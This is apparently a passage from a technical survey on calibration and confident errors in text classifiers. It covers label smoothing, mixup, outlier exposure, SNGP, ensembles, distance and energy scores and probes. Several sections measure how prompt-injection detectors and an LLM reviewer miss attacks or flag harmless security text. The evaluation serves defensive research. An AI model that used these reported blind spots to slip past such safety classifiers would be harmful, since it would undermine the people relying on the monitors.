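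The smoothed models did not make fewer errors on familiar text. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) reports that BERT's accuracy on the same tasks was 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points lower with smoothing.

Smoothing can also make the ranking worse. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) attributes this to how smoothing changes the gradient on the largest logit. For example, with ten classes and α = 0.1 spread over all ten, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and every other class has a target of 0.01.

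- If the classifier's answer is right, the target for the largest logit falls from 1 to 0.91, which pushes that logit down.
- If the answer is wrong, the target for the largest logit rises from 0 to 0.01, which pushes it slightly up.

Label smoothing therefore lowers confidence more on right answers than on wrong ones, which narrows the confidence gap between them. An operator who accepts only confident answers may then accept more errors, even if ECE has improved.

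Heavy label smoothing can remove nearly all high-confidence errors without helping the classifier tell which answers are wrong. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) reports results for BERT trained on film reviews with α = 0.45, which gives the labelled class a target of 0.775. On reworded reviews that the classifier got wrong, its average confidence was 0.64 to 0.68, depending on the rewording method, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 without smoothing. Much of this drop follows from the target, since a classifier that matched it would rarely give any answer a confidence of 0.9. But with smoothing, rewording also changed the classifier's answer less often, which the target alone does not explain. This improvement in robustness was generally smaller on text from other sources.

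Recent work applies label smoothing to language models, with better results. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models to follow instructions, with and without smoothing, and tested them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With one set of instructions, smoothing lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.071 to 0.014, LLaMA3-8B's from 0.038 to 0.016 and Gemma2-2B's from 0.353 to 0.016. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the models made about as many errors with smoothing as without it. The study did not measure whether smoothing made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

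Smoothing helped much less with LLaMA3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with a small feature vector and a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so there is little for smoothing to correct. Gemma2-2B is an exception, because it has a small feature vector and a very large vocabulary but was the most overconfident of the three models in the main test. They attribute this to the limit on the size of Gemma2's logits, but by their own theorem, smaller logits should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

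### Mixup

Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two examples. If x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and y₁ and y₂ are their labels, written as probabilities, the blend is

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Words cannot be averaged, so text classifiers blend the vectors that represent them, either at the input or in a later layer. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a positive and a negative film review has a target of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative. The classifier should therefore learn to change its confidence gradually between the classes instead of jumping from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other.

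In Park and Caragea's tests, blending random pairs of training examples at the input raised ECE in 10 of 12 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. BERT's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.077 on SNLI and from 0.071 to 0.195 on MNLI. Its accuracy fell on all six datasets, by up to 4.4 points.

Mixup's results look better after temperature scaling. With temperatures fitted on the training datasets, mixup gave a lower ECE than ordinary fine-tuning in five of the six tests on new datasets. On HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was 0.042 with mixup and temperature scaling, compared with 0.128 with temperature scaling alone. Mixup may therefore help a single temperature work for both familiar and unfamiliar text, even when it makes the unscaled scores worse.

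Park and Caragea also tried choosing the pairs more carefully. They averaged each training example's margin in favour of its correct label over training, and called examples above the median easy and the rest hard. They then blended each example with two from the other group, one with a similar effect on the loss and one with a very different effect. Without temperature scaling, this lowered BERT's ECE on all six datasets, for example from 0.071 to 0.027 on MNLI. Accuracy hardly changed, and they did not measure ranking.

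### Artificial inputs near and far from the data

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the ordinary loss. Both use artificial inputs made by slightly changing the vectors that represent a training text's words.

loss = cross-entropy + on-manifold term + off-manifold term

"Manifold" means the region where real texts lie. For the on-manifold term, a small change moves a text's features towards those of another training text, and the target becomes 90% of the first text's label and 10% of the second's. This resembles mixup but stays closer to real text. For the off-manifold term, a change ten times larger moves the text in the direction that increases its loss, which should take it outside the region of real text. This term penalizes any confident answer and is lowest when every class gets equal probability.

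The experiments tested BERT on six topic-classification tasks with between 8 and 134 classes. The table gives averages over the six tasks. The last two columns show how well low confidence identified wrong answers and unfamiliar texts. Each is an F1 score averaged over confidence cutoffs up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | ECE | Accuracy | Finding wrong answers | Finding unfamiliar texts |
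|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.092 | 79.8% | 9.7 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 0.050 | 79.8% | 13.3 | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 79.9% | 13.8 | 27.4 |
| Mixup | 0.056 | 79.9% | 12.8 | 25.7 |
| Both added terms | 0.035 | 79.8% | 18.3 | 37.4 |

None of the methods made the classifier noticeably more accurate. Label smoothing and mixup lowered ECE in the tests by Kong and colleagues but often raised it in those by Desai and Durrett and by Park and Caragea. BERT's initial calibration probably explains much of this difference. It was badly overconfident on Kong and colleagues' topic tasks, so lowering its confidence helped, but it was already nearly calibrated on familiar text in the other studies, where the same change did harm. Kong and colleagues also chose the settings for each method by its ECE on held-out data.

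The last two columns measure more than ranking. Temperature scaling raised both scores, although it can change the order of answers only slightly. Kong and colleagues chose this measure because AUROC can be high even when every error has high confidence. The scores therefore show that more errors and unfamiliar texts fell below a confidence of 0.5, but not how much the ranking improved.

The off-manifold term helped most with text that was very unlike the training data. A newsgroup classifier scored 63.9 at recognizing film-review sentences as unfamiliar with both terms, and 43.9 without the off-manifold term. On posts from five newsgroups it had not seen in training, it scored only 9.7 with both terms, so it probably still gave most of these posts a confidence above 0.5.

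### Outlier exposure

Like the off-manifold term, outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure of some inputs, but it uses real text instead of artificial inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a loss on unrelated texts that is lowest when every class has the same probability:

loss = −ln p(labelled class), averaged over training texts + λ × average of −ln p(class), taken over all classes and outlier texts

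With two classes, the added loss on an outlier rises from 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 to 3.45 at 0.999, so it pushes the outlier's margin towards zero. The ordinary loss still separates the training texts by class.

For text, they used small recurrent networks, which predate BERT. They set λ = 1 and used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. They then tested whether low confidence could identify text from ten other collections that were not used as outliers in training. The table gives average results.

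| Training data | AUROC, before → after | Familiar texts flagged when 90% of unfamiliar texts are caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 0.827 → 0.977 | 42.4% → 4.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.821 → 0.993 | 43.5% → 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.616 → 0.893 | 74.9% → 27.3% |

This improves the ranking by moving unfamiliar texts down relative to familiar ones, but it does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For the film-review classifier, the unfamiliar texts included IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews, which have a correct sentiment. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC for spotting IMDB reviews from 0.54 to 0.86, so it lowered the classifier's confidence on reviews that it might have classified correctly. That is useful for text that belongs to no class, but it can cause correct answers to be rejected on text from a new source.

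The choice of outliers matters. Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the training text more closely, because otherwise the network could use easy cues to tell them from the training text and learn little about other unfamiliar text. In their image experiments, random noise was a poor substitute for varied real images. They chose λ so that it had a negligible effect on accuracy, so the method was not meant to reduce errors on the original task. They measured calibration only for images.

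Because security manuals have a correct label, a developer can add them to the harmless class in a prompt-injection detector's training data. Training the detector to give them a score of 0.5 instead would stop its high-confidence errors on them, but it would still not classify them as harmless.

### Calibration rewards

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for a correct answer, whatever confidence it gives. Developers can include confidence in the reward by using a proper score. Let *right* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the model's stated confidence. One such reward is

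reward = right − (right − q)²

If an answer has a true chance *c* of being right and the model states a confidence *q*, the average reward is c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q². This is highest, at c², when q = c. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 1 gives an average reward of 0.20, while a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.36. The average reward is also higher when the model chooses answers that are more likely to be right, because c² rises with c.

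Log loss is also a proper score, but subtracting it from the reward for correctness can encourage wrong answers. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, its best stated confidence is 0.5, which gives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Choosing a label that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would give a higher reward of 0.

A calibration reward has the same limitation as other training on labelled text, because it rewards accurate confidence only on the texts used in training. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning with log loss calibrated a model much better than reinforcement learning for correct answers. This supports using a proper score on familiar tasks, but it does not show that the benefit would carry over to a new kind of text.

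### Retraining on hard-benign text

Shire and Kim tried to reduce the number of errors directly. They added 419 harmless texts with security-related language to the training data of their prompt-injection detectors, which enlarged it by about 1.5%. The new texts resembled the hard-benign examples they had written for PIDS-Bench, but none appeared in any test set. They retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each with the same settings as before. The table gives averages over the five runs, and the hard-benign results use a threshold of 0.5.

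| | DeBERTa, before → after | DistilBERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-benign flagged, written for the test | 48.1% → 0.1% | 48.4% → 1.2% |
| Hard-benign flagged, public sources | 31.4% → 31.0% | 46.1% → 39.0% |
| Hard-benign flagged, all 1,472 | 38.3% → 18.4% | 47.0% → 23.6% |
| F1, familiar text | 0.988 → 0.989 | 0.983 → 0.983 |
| F1, medical, legal, financial and code-related text | 0.960 → 0.947 | 0.889 → 0.862 |

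The overall false-positive rate halved, but nearly all of the improvement came from texts like those added to training. On public texts, DeBERTa's change was no larger than the normal variation between runs (p = 0.90), and DistilBERT's drop of 7 percentage points was too inconsistent across the five runs to be convincing (p = 0.13). The improvement did not come from a shift in the threshold, because the overall false-positive rate barely changed when Shire and Kim tested the original detectors at the thresholds selected for the retrained ones.

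They also repeated the training with 100, 200, 300 and 419 added texts. Adding more texts of the same kind did not steadily lower the false-positive rate on public texts, which stayed far above their 10% target every time.

Errors on the written texts nearly disappeared with no loss of F1 on familiar text, which shows that both encoders can tell such texts from attacks. Those errors therefore came from what the detectors had learned, not from a limit of the architecture. Missing training coverage explains the pattern well, since errors disappeared on the kinds of text the new examples covered and mostly remained elsewhere.

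The result also limits the claim that security vocabulary causes the false alarms. If such words were the main cause on public texts, adding harmless examples with similar language should have reduced false alarms there too. The public texts may trigger the detectors through other features, such as an instruction-like form that the added examples did not cover well. Or the detectors may still respond to security words except in texts written in the style of the added examples, which may also be true of Li and Liu's retrained detector.

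Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless texts that matched the public sources. They also suggest retraining with one source left out, which would help to separate the two explanations. If false alarms decreased only on the sources included in training, the detector would mainly have lacked coverage of those sources. If they also decreased on the omitted source, that would suggest that the new examples had weakened a feature common to all the sources. The results should include margins, because the published retraining results do not show whether the remaining false alarms became less confident.

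### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a training text edited just enough to change its correct label. For instance, "a gripping film with a slow start" could become "a tedious film with a slow start" and be relabeled as negative. Both versions contain "with a slow start", so the classifier has to use the words that changed to tell them apart. Shire and Kim cite work by Wang and Culotta, who identified words that probably determine the label and added examples with the opposite meaning and label. Their classifiers stayed accurate on shifted data where an ordinary classifier became much less accurate.

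Adding harmless examples that contain a suspect word works in a similar way. In the earlier example, a word adds 4.6 to the attack margin because it appears in 20% of attacks but only 0.2% of harmless texts. If the training set has 10,000 harmless texts, adding 180 more that contain the word raises its frequency in harmless text to about 2% and halves its contribution to 2.3. Removing the contribution completely would take 2,475 added texts instead of 180. These figures assume that the classifier weighs the word independently of everything else, which a neural network might not do. It could learn that the word is harmless only in texts that resemble the added ones, as may have happened in PIDS-Bench.

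To write good counterfactuals, developers need to know which parts of a text define its class and which only tend to appear with it. They also need editors who leave no consistent stylistic traces, since a classifier could use these as a new shortcut. If the edits are good, the method can reduce errors as well as confidence, because it changes which features predict the label.

### Debiasing losses

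A debiasing loss leaves the training texts unchanged but reduces what the classifier learns from examples that a known shortcut can solve. A developer first trains a second model that sees only the shortcut. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, that model might see only how many words the sentences share. Let *b* be the probability that it gives to the correct label of a training example. The main classifier can then use *b* in several ways:

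- **Reweighting** multiplies the example's loss by 1 − b. If the shortcut model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the example counts for only a hundredth of its usual weight.
- **A product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and rescales them to add up to one. With two classes, this adds their margins. If the shortcut contributes 4.6 of a total margin of 6.9, the main classifier needs to supply only 2.3. The developer discards the shortcut model after training, and the main classifier's confidence on that example is then 0.91 instead of 0.999.
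- **Confidence regularization** gives the main classifier softer targets on examples the shortcut solves. It takes the probabilities of an ordinarily trained classifier and divides their logits by a temperature of 1/(1 − b). With b = 0.99, the temperature is 100, and a margin of 7 becomes a target of only 0.52.

Confidence regularization uses the temperature scaling formula, but it applies a different temperature to each training example, before the final classifier has learned its features. It can therefore lower confidence more on texts with the shortcut than on other texts, and it can also change the classifier's answers.

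All three methods depend on the shortcut model. If the developer has not identified a shortcut, the loss will not reduce its influence. A small or briefly trained network can replace a hand-built shortcut model, on the assumption that it learns shortcuts first. But such a network also learns genuine features that are easy to use, and the loss would then discourage the main classifier from using those too. A shortcut can also carry useful evidence. Typicality does so for detectors of AI-written text, and Smirnov's attempts to remove it either left most of the false alarms or damaged detection.

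## Remedies in the architecture and in the hidden states

To tell apart two texts with the same logits, a method must use information that the logits leave out. The feature vector contains some of this information, since a two-class head uses only one direction of that vector. Earlier layers may contain more. Separately trained copies of a classifier can also disagree about a text even when each copy is confident.

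### Distance-aware output layers

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) modified BERT using a two-part method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). The modified model is less confident on inputs far from its training data, as BERT already is on inputs near the decision boundary.

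The first part, spectral normalization, works against feature collapse. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and SNGP rescales the weights during training to limit how much that correction can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the limit is α, a network with *n* such layers multiplies every distance by at least (1 − α)ⁿ and at most (1 + α)ⁿ, so two different inputs never get identical features when α is below 1. But the guarantee is weak in a deep network. With α = 0.5 and 12 layers, the lower bound is about 0.0002. The proof also covers only layers that apply a weight matrix and a simple nonlinearity, which excludes attention.

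The second part replaces the head with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two texts with feature vectors h and h′ is exp(−|h − h′|²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. For each text, the new layer computes logits and a variance, which is large when the training data say little about what the logits should be. A longer version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), combines them as follows:

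new logits = logits / √(1 + (π/8) × variance)

Each text gets its own temperature, computed from its feature vector. A variance of 1 gives a temperature of 1.18, and a variance of 7.6 gives 2. Like any temperature, this one cannot change which class is most probable. Far from the training data, the logits also shrink towards zero, so the probabilities approach an even split.

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP on CLINC, a set of virtual assistant requests. They trained BERT to recognize 150 intents, then added requests that matched none of them. The comparison included a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained copies, and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs of one network with random units switched off. AUROC here measures how well the classifier's uncertainty identifies the out-of-scope requests.

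| Method | Accuracy on known intents | ECE | AUROC | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 86 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84 ms |

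SNGP recognized out-of-scope requests about as well as the ensemble in a fifth of the time. It needed both parts, because either one alone gave a worse ECE than ordinary BERT. A classifier should abstain on out-of-scope requests, but a harmless security manual has a correct class even though it may resemble an attack, so these results don't show how SNGP would score one.

### An extra class

A classifier can also have an additional class for inputs that fit none of the others. An ordinary extra class offers no guarantee far from the training data, because its logit grows no faster than the rest. Rashid and colleagues therefore built its logit from squares:

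extra logit = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + … + b, with every w positive

Suppose an input's feature vector grows in proportion to *t* as the input moves away from the data. An original class has a logit of 2*t*, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1*t*² − 5. At *t* = 4, the logits are 8 and −3.4, so the classifier picks the original class. At *t* = 30, they are 60 and 85, so it picks the extra class. Rashid and colleagues, who train the extra class on unrelated examples like those used for outlier exposure, prove that with this design no original class's probability can approach 1 far from the data. This removes the problem that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks.

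They tested the method only on images and left language models to future work. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it accepted none of the artificial images far outside the normal range. On more realistic unfamiliar images, a classifier for ten kinds of object accepted 6.0% with the squared logit, 5.7% with an ordinary extra class, and 11.7% after outlier exposure. Squaring the logit therefore had no advantage over an ordinary extra class on the inputs that a deployed classifier is more likely to receive.

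They would probably matter even less for text. Layer normalization keeps the feature vector from growing, so the squared logit cannot outgrow the others. If a normalized vector fed directly into the head and all the weights *w* were equal, the extra logit would be the same for every text. Any benefit would then have to come from what the network learned from the outlier examples. The extra class adds almost no computation, but the developer has to collect those examples.

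### Ensembles and Bayesian layers

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but notes that it does not capture differences between the solutions that separate training runs can reach. An ensemble captures these differences. Suppose three separately trained copies of an attack detector score a security manual at 0.999, 0.99 and 0.02. The average is 0.67, so the manual is no longer a high-confidence error. If the third copy had also learned to associate security vocabulary with attacks and gave 0.98, the average would be 0.99 and the high-confidence error would remain.

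Copies of a network trained on the same data are likely to learn many of the same features. *A Simple Approach* warns that if the individual networks are consistently overconfident far from the data, their ensemble can be too. But an ensemble can correct predicted labels as well as confidence scores. On CLINC, it reduced the error rate on known intents from 3.5% to 2.5%, but required training ten networks and about eight times the running time. An ensemble of SNGP networks raised AUROC a little further, to 0.973.

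A Bayesian last layer is a less computationally demanding way to represent several possible classifiers. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight in that layer. The Bayesian version uses a normal distribution around that value and averages the predictions over it. The distribution is narrow where the training data determine the weights well and wide elsewhere.

In the two-dimensional example from the section on training, the classes lie around (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and a text at (4, 9) has a margin of 8 and a confidence of 0.9997. Suppose the training texts vary little in the second entry, so the data leave a variance of 1 in the second weight but only 0.01 in the first. The variance of the text's margin is then

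4² × 0.01 + 9² × 1 = 81.2

The formula used in SNGP converts this to a temperature of 5.7, which lowers the confidence to 0.80. A typical text at (4, 0) has a variance of only 0.16 and keeps a confidence of 0.9996.

SNGP's output layer is a Bayesian last layer on transformed features, so the CLINC row without spectral normalization shows the effect of such a layer alone on text. The layer raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.941 but tripled ECE. Feature collapse also limits what such a layer can detect.

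Bayesian low-rank adapters extend the idea into the encoder. In low-rank fine-tuning, the developer freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the original. Placing a distribution over those 12,288 numbers lets a text's feature vector vary too, whereas a Bayesian last layer keeps it fixed. The method still needs approximations, because the full covariance matrix for this one adapter would have 151 million entries. Averaging over samples also takes one run of the network per sample. The CLINC comparison did not include Bayesian low-rank adapters, so their results on text cannot be compared with SNGP's.

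### Distances in feature space

Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and compute a second number from its hidden states. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text lies from the nearest class centre, relative to how much the training texts vary in each direction. If μ is the centre and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within a class, then

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the two entries are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. For a text at (4, 3), distance² = (0/1)² + (3/0.5)² = 36, so the distance is 6. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of familiar texts lie within 2.45 of their class centre, so 2.45 is a reasonable cutoff.

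| Text | Feature vector | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical attack | (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 | no |
| Unfamiliar text | (4, 3) | 0.9997 | 6 | yes |
| Very unfamiliar text | (4, 9) | 0.9997 | 18 | yes |
| Text near the boundary | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 3 | yes |
| Harmless security manual | (4.5, 0.5) | 0.9999 | 1.1 | no |

The distance flags two texts whose confidence scores are typical of attacks. But the security manual lies among the attacks in feature space, so neither its distance nor its confidence flags it.

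Nearest-neighbour distance compares a text with the most similar training texts and does not assume a normal distribution. It requires storing the feature vectors of all training texts, which would take about 83 megabytes for the 27,093 in PIDS-Bench at 768 entries per vector. Mahalanobis distance requires only the class centres and one matrix. Calculating either distance takes little compute compared with running the encoder.

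The choice of features matters more than the amount of computation. Chen and colleagues got the best results with pre-trained features for text from new sources and with fine-tuned features for text from new classes, so a developer who expects both would have to run both encoders.

### The energy score

The energy score uses only the logits:

energy = −ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Lower energy is supposed to indicate more familiar text. The sentence "I hate this so much!" had logits of 4.17 and −3.35, which give an energy of −4.17. Adding 100 to both logits would leave the confidence unchanged but lower the energy to −104.17. Energy can therefore distinguish some texts that have the same confidence, but not texts that have the same logits.

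In a two-class detector, the energy score may add very little beyond confidence. During ordinary training, the slopes of the log loss with respect to the two logits always sum to zero, so each step pushes the logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. They tend to end up as near mirror images, like 4.17 and −3.35. If they were exact mirror images, the size of the margin would determine the energy, and energy would rank texts exactly as confidence does.

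### Human writing as the outlier

Energy becomes more useful if a developer trains the network to produce it. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) do this for detectors of AI-written text. They argue that human writing is too varied to form a single class, so their detectors learn the region that AI text occupies and label anything outside it as human. One version trains the encoder to give AI text low energy and human text high energy. Another, DeepSVDD, pulls AI texts towards a single point in feature space and uses the distance from that point as the score.

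The table compares both with an ordinary two-class head on three collections. Each cell gives AUROC and then the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the positive class.

| Method | DeepFake | M4 (several languages) | RAID (includes altered text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 0.890 / 76% | 0.846 / 83% | 0.845 / 84% |
| DeepSVDD | 0.983 / 9% | 0.964 / 18% | 0.947 / 38% |
| Energy | 0.976 / 12% | 0.962 / 11% | 0.936 / 28% |

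DeepSVDD also kept an AUROC of 0.979 on topics absent from training and 0.934 on text from new AI models. DeTeCtive, an earlier trained detector, scored 0.765 and 0.843 in the same tests.

These are large improvements, but the outlier approach may not explain all of them. Every version also has a training term that pushes AI and human texts apart, so human texts still shape the features. The energy version also starts from the weights of DeTeCtive, which was already trained on both kinds of text. Zeng and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that a two-class detector can perform almost perfectly on its training distribution and much worse on more varied human text. The theorem proves that such a detector exists, but not that training tends to produce one.

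Their averages also do not show what happens to formal human essays. If such an essay lies close to the AI texts in feature space, the detector would still classify it as AI-written, and could do so with as much confidence as before. The detector would also classify text from a new AI model as human if that text lies far from the centre.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on another network's hidden states. A developer could train one to predict whether the main classifier's answer is wrong. The probe would need examples of errors to learn from, but a main classifier that gets 99% of its validation texts right supplies only about ten errors per thousand texts, all of them on text similar to its training data.

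A probe trained to recognize unusual input avoids this shortage, but it may be a poor predictor of errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Their linear probes distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five cases. Probes trained on four kinds of alteration also recognized a fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91.

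The same probes could not predict which alterations would lead to a wrong final answer. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues had trained them to find the alterations, so a probe trained directly on wrong answers might do better. Arithmetic is also very different from text classification. Still, the experiment shows that a network's hidden states can contain clear evidence of a problem with the input without indicating whether the answer will be wrong.

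### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Classifiers are often right about unfamiliar text. The film-review RoBERTa, for example, classified 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly. A detector of unfamiliar text cannot label the text it flags, so people would have to do that. If a perfect detector sent them 1,000 of those Yelp reviews, they would find 56 errors and redo 944 correct answers.

Research on out-of-distribution detection usually rewards a method for flagging every out-of-distribution input. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that the stated purpose of these methods is to catch a classifier's mistakes. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, directly tests how well methods do this for image classifiers on familiar images, damaged images, unfamiliar members of known classes, and new classes. It measures the error rate among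 accepted answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds, so lower is better.

None of the tested methods from the research literature beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range. Mahalanobis distance did better on some new classes. When an image classifier for ten kinds of object also received pictures from another collection, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.185 and confidence scored 0.208, where lower is better. But on unfamiliar members of known classes in the BREEDS collection, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.159 and confidence scored 0.105. Security manuals and formal essays resemble the BREEDS case because they belong to classes that the detector already has.

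FD-Shifts contains no text, so it cannot show which method is best for text classifiers. The CLINC and Chen experiments cannot either, because they tested methods on recognizing unfamiliar text instead of detecting errors.

Softmax confidence did this well only when Jaeger and colleagues calculated it precisely. At the usual 32-bit precision, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, and answers that share a score of 1 cannot be ranked against each other. For one image classifier, this lowered the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax fixes the problem, so temperature scaling does have a small role in ranking. Jev's rounding to two decimals causes the same problem at much smaller margins, and the user cannot undo it.

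A distance check also misses any hard-benign text that is as close to the attacks as the security manual in the table above is. It is unclear how many of the texts in PIDS-Bench are that close, but measuring their distances would be a quick way to find out.

### Abstention and the order of review

A risk–coverage curve shows what an operator gains by sending a classifier's less confident answers to people. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. Here is the curve for the ten invented predictions from the first section, which include wrong answers at 0.97, 0.73 and 0.52:

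| Answers accepted | Lowest accepted confidence | Errors accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.58 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0% |

Sending three answers for review removes two errors and halves the risk. After that, more review raises the risk for a while, because it removes only correct answers. Reviewers reach the wrong answer with 0.97 confidence only after checking seven others, five of which are right.

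Averaged over all ten levels of coverage, the risk is 0.19. It would be 0.06 if the three wrong answers had the lowest confidence, and about 0.30 if the order were random. High-confidence errors raise this average more than other errors because they stay among the accepted answers until coverage is very low. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the risk-coverage curve, but SNGP, an ensemble or a distance score can, because they can cause a confident error to be rejected earlier.

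Reviewers also make mistakes. Lan and colleagues set a low threshold for their GPT-5.5 reviewer so that it would catch nearly every attack, and it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts in the sample used to set that threshold. In the main test, the reviewer had to check about 92% of all texts to keep missed attacks below 1%, and the combined systems flagged 41% to 46% of the harmless texts.

### Replacing the encoder

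A general language model or a typed decision model may have learned from a broader range of text than a fine-tuned encoder. Lan and colleagues compared all three on their 47,611 texts, using a threshold of 0.5 unless the row lists another.

| | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Jev | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.871 | 0.897 |
| Attacks missed | 93% | 65% | 17% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 10% | 5% | 13% |
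| Average attack score of missed attacks | 0.011 | 0.163 | 0.059 |
| Attacks caught if 1% of harmless texts are flagged | 1% | 13% | 8% |
| Average time per text | 44 ms | 191 ms | 3,890 ms |

GPT-5.5 missed far fewer attacks than the encoder but took almost ninety times as long to run. When it did miss an attack, its confidence that the text was harmless still averaged 0.94. Jev was less confident in its misses but missed many more attacks. Both models also gave some harmless texts such high attack scores that a threshold flagging only 1% of harmless texts would catch at most about one attack in eight.

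The rate of high-confidence errors varies widely between language models. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests on social-science labels, about 1% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were high-confidence errors, compared with about 31% of Qwen 235B's. Claude's rate was lower partly because it was confident less often, so an operator who accepted only its confident answers would have to send about 80% of items for review.

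Šuppa and Kopčan tried accepting only Jev's confident answers on 13 test sets. When Jev answered every item, it was less accurate than the published method on six of the sets. Raising the confidence threshold brought Jev up to the published accuracy on three of those six in most trials, while it still answered 41% to 87% of the items. No threshold worked on the other three, which involve matching text to cyberattack techniques.

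Jev also made high-confidence errors on intent detection. It chose the right intent for 92.6% of requests from CLINC, but for 1.8% of the requests in a calibration sample it gave the right intent a probability that rounded to 0.00. Šuppa and Kopčan wanted to turn its probabilities into short lists of intents that would include the right one 99% of the time. Because of those zeros, only lists of every intent met the target.
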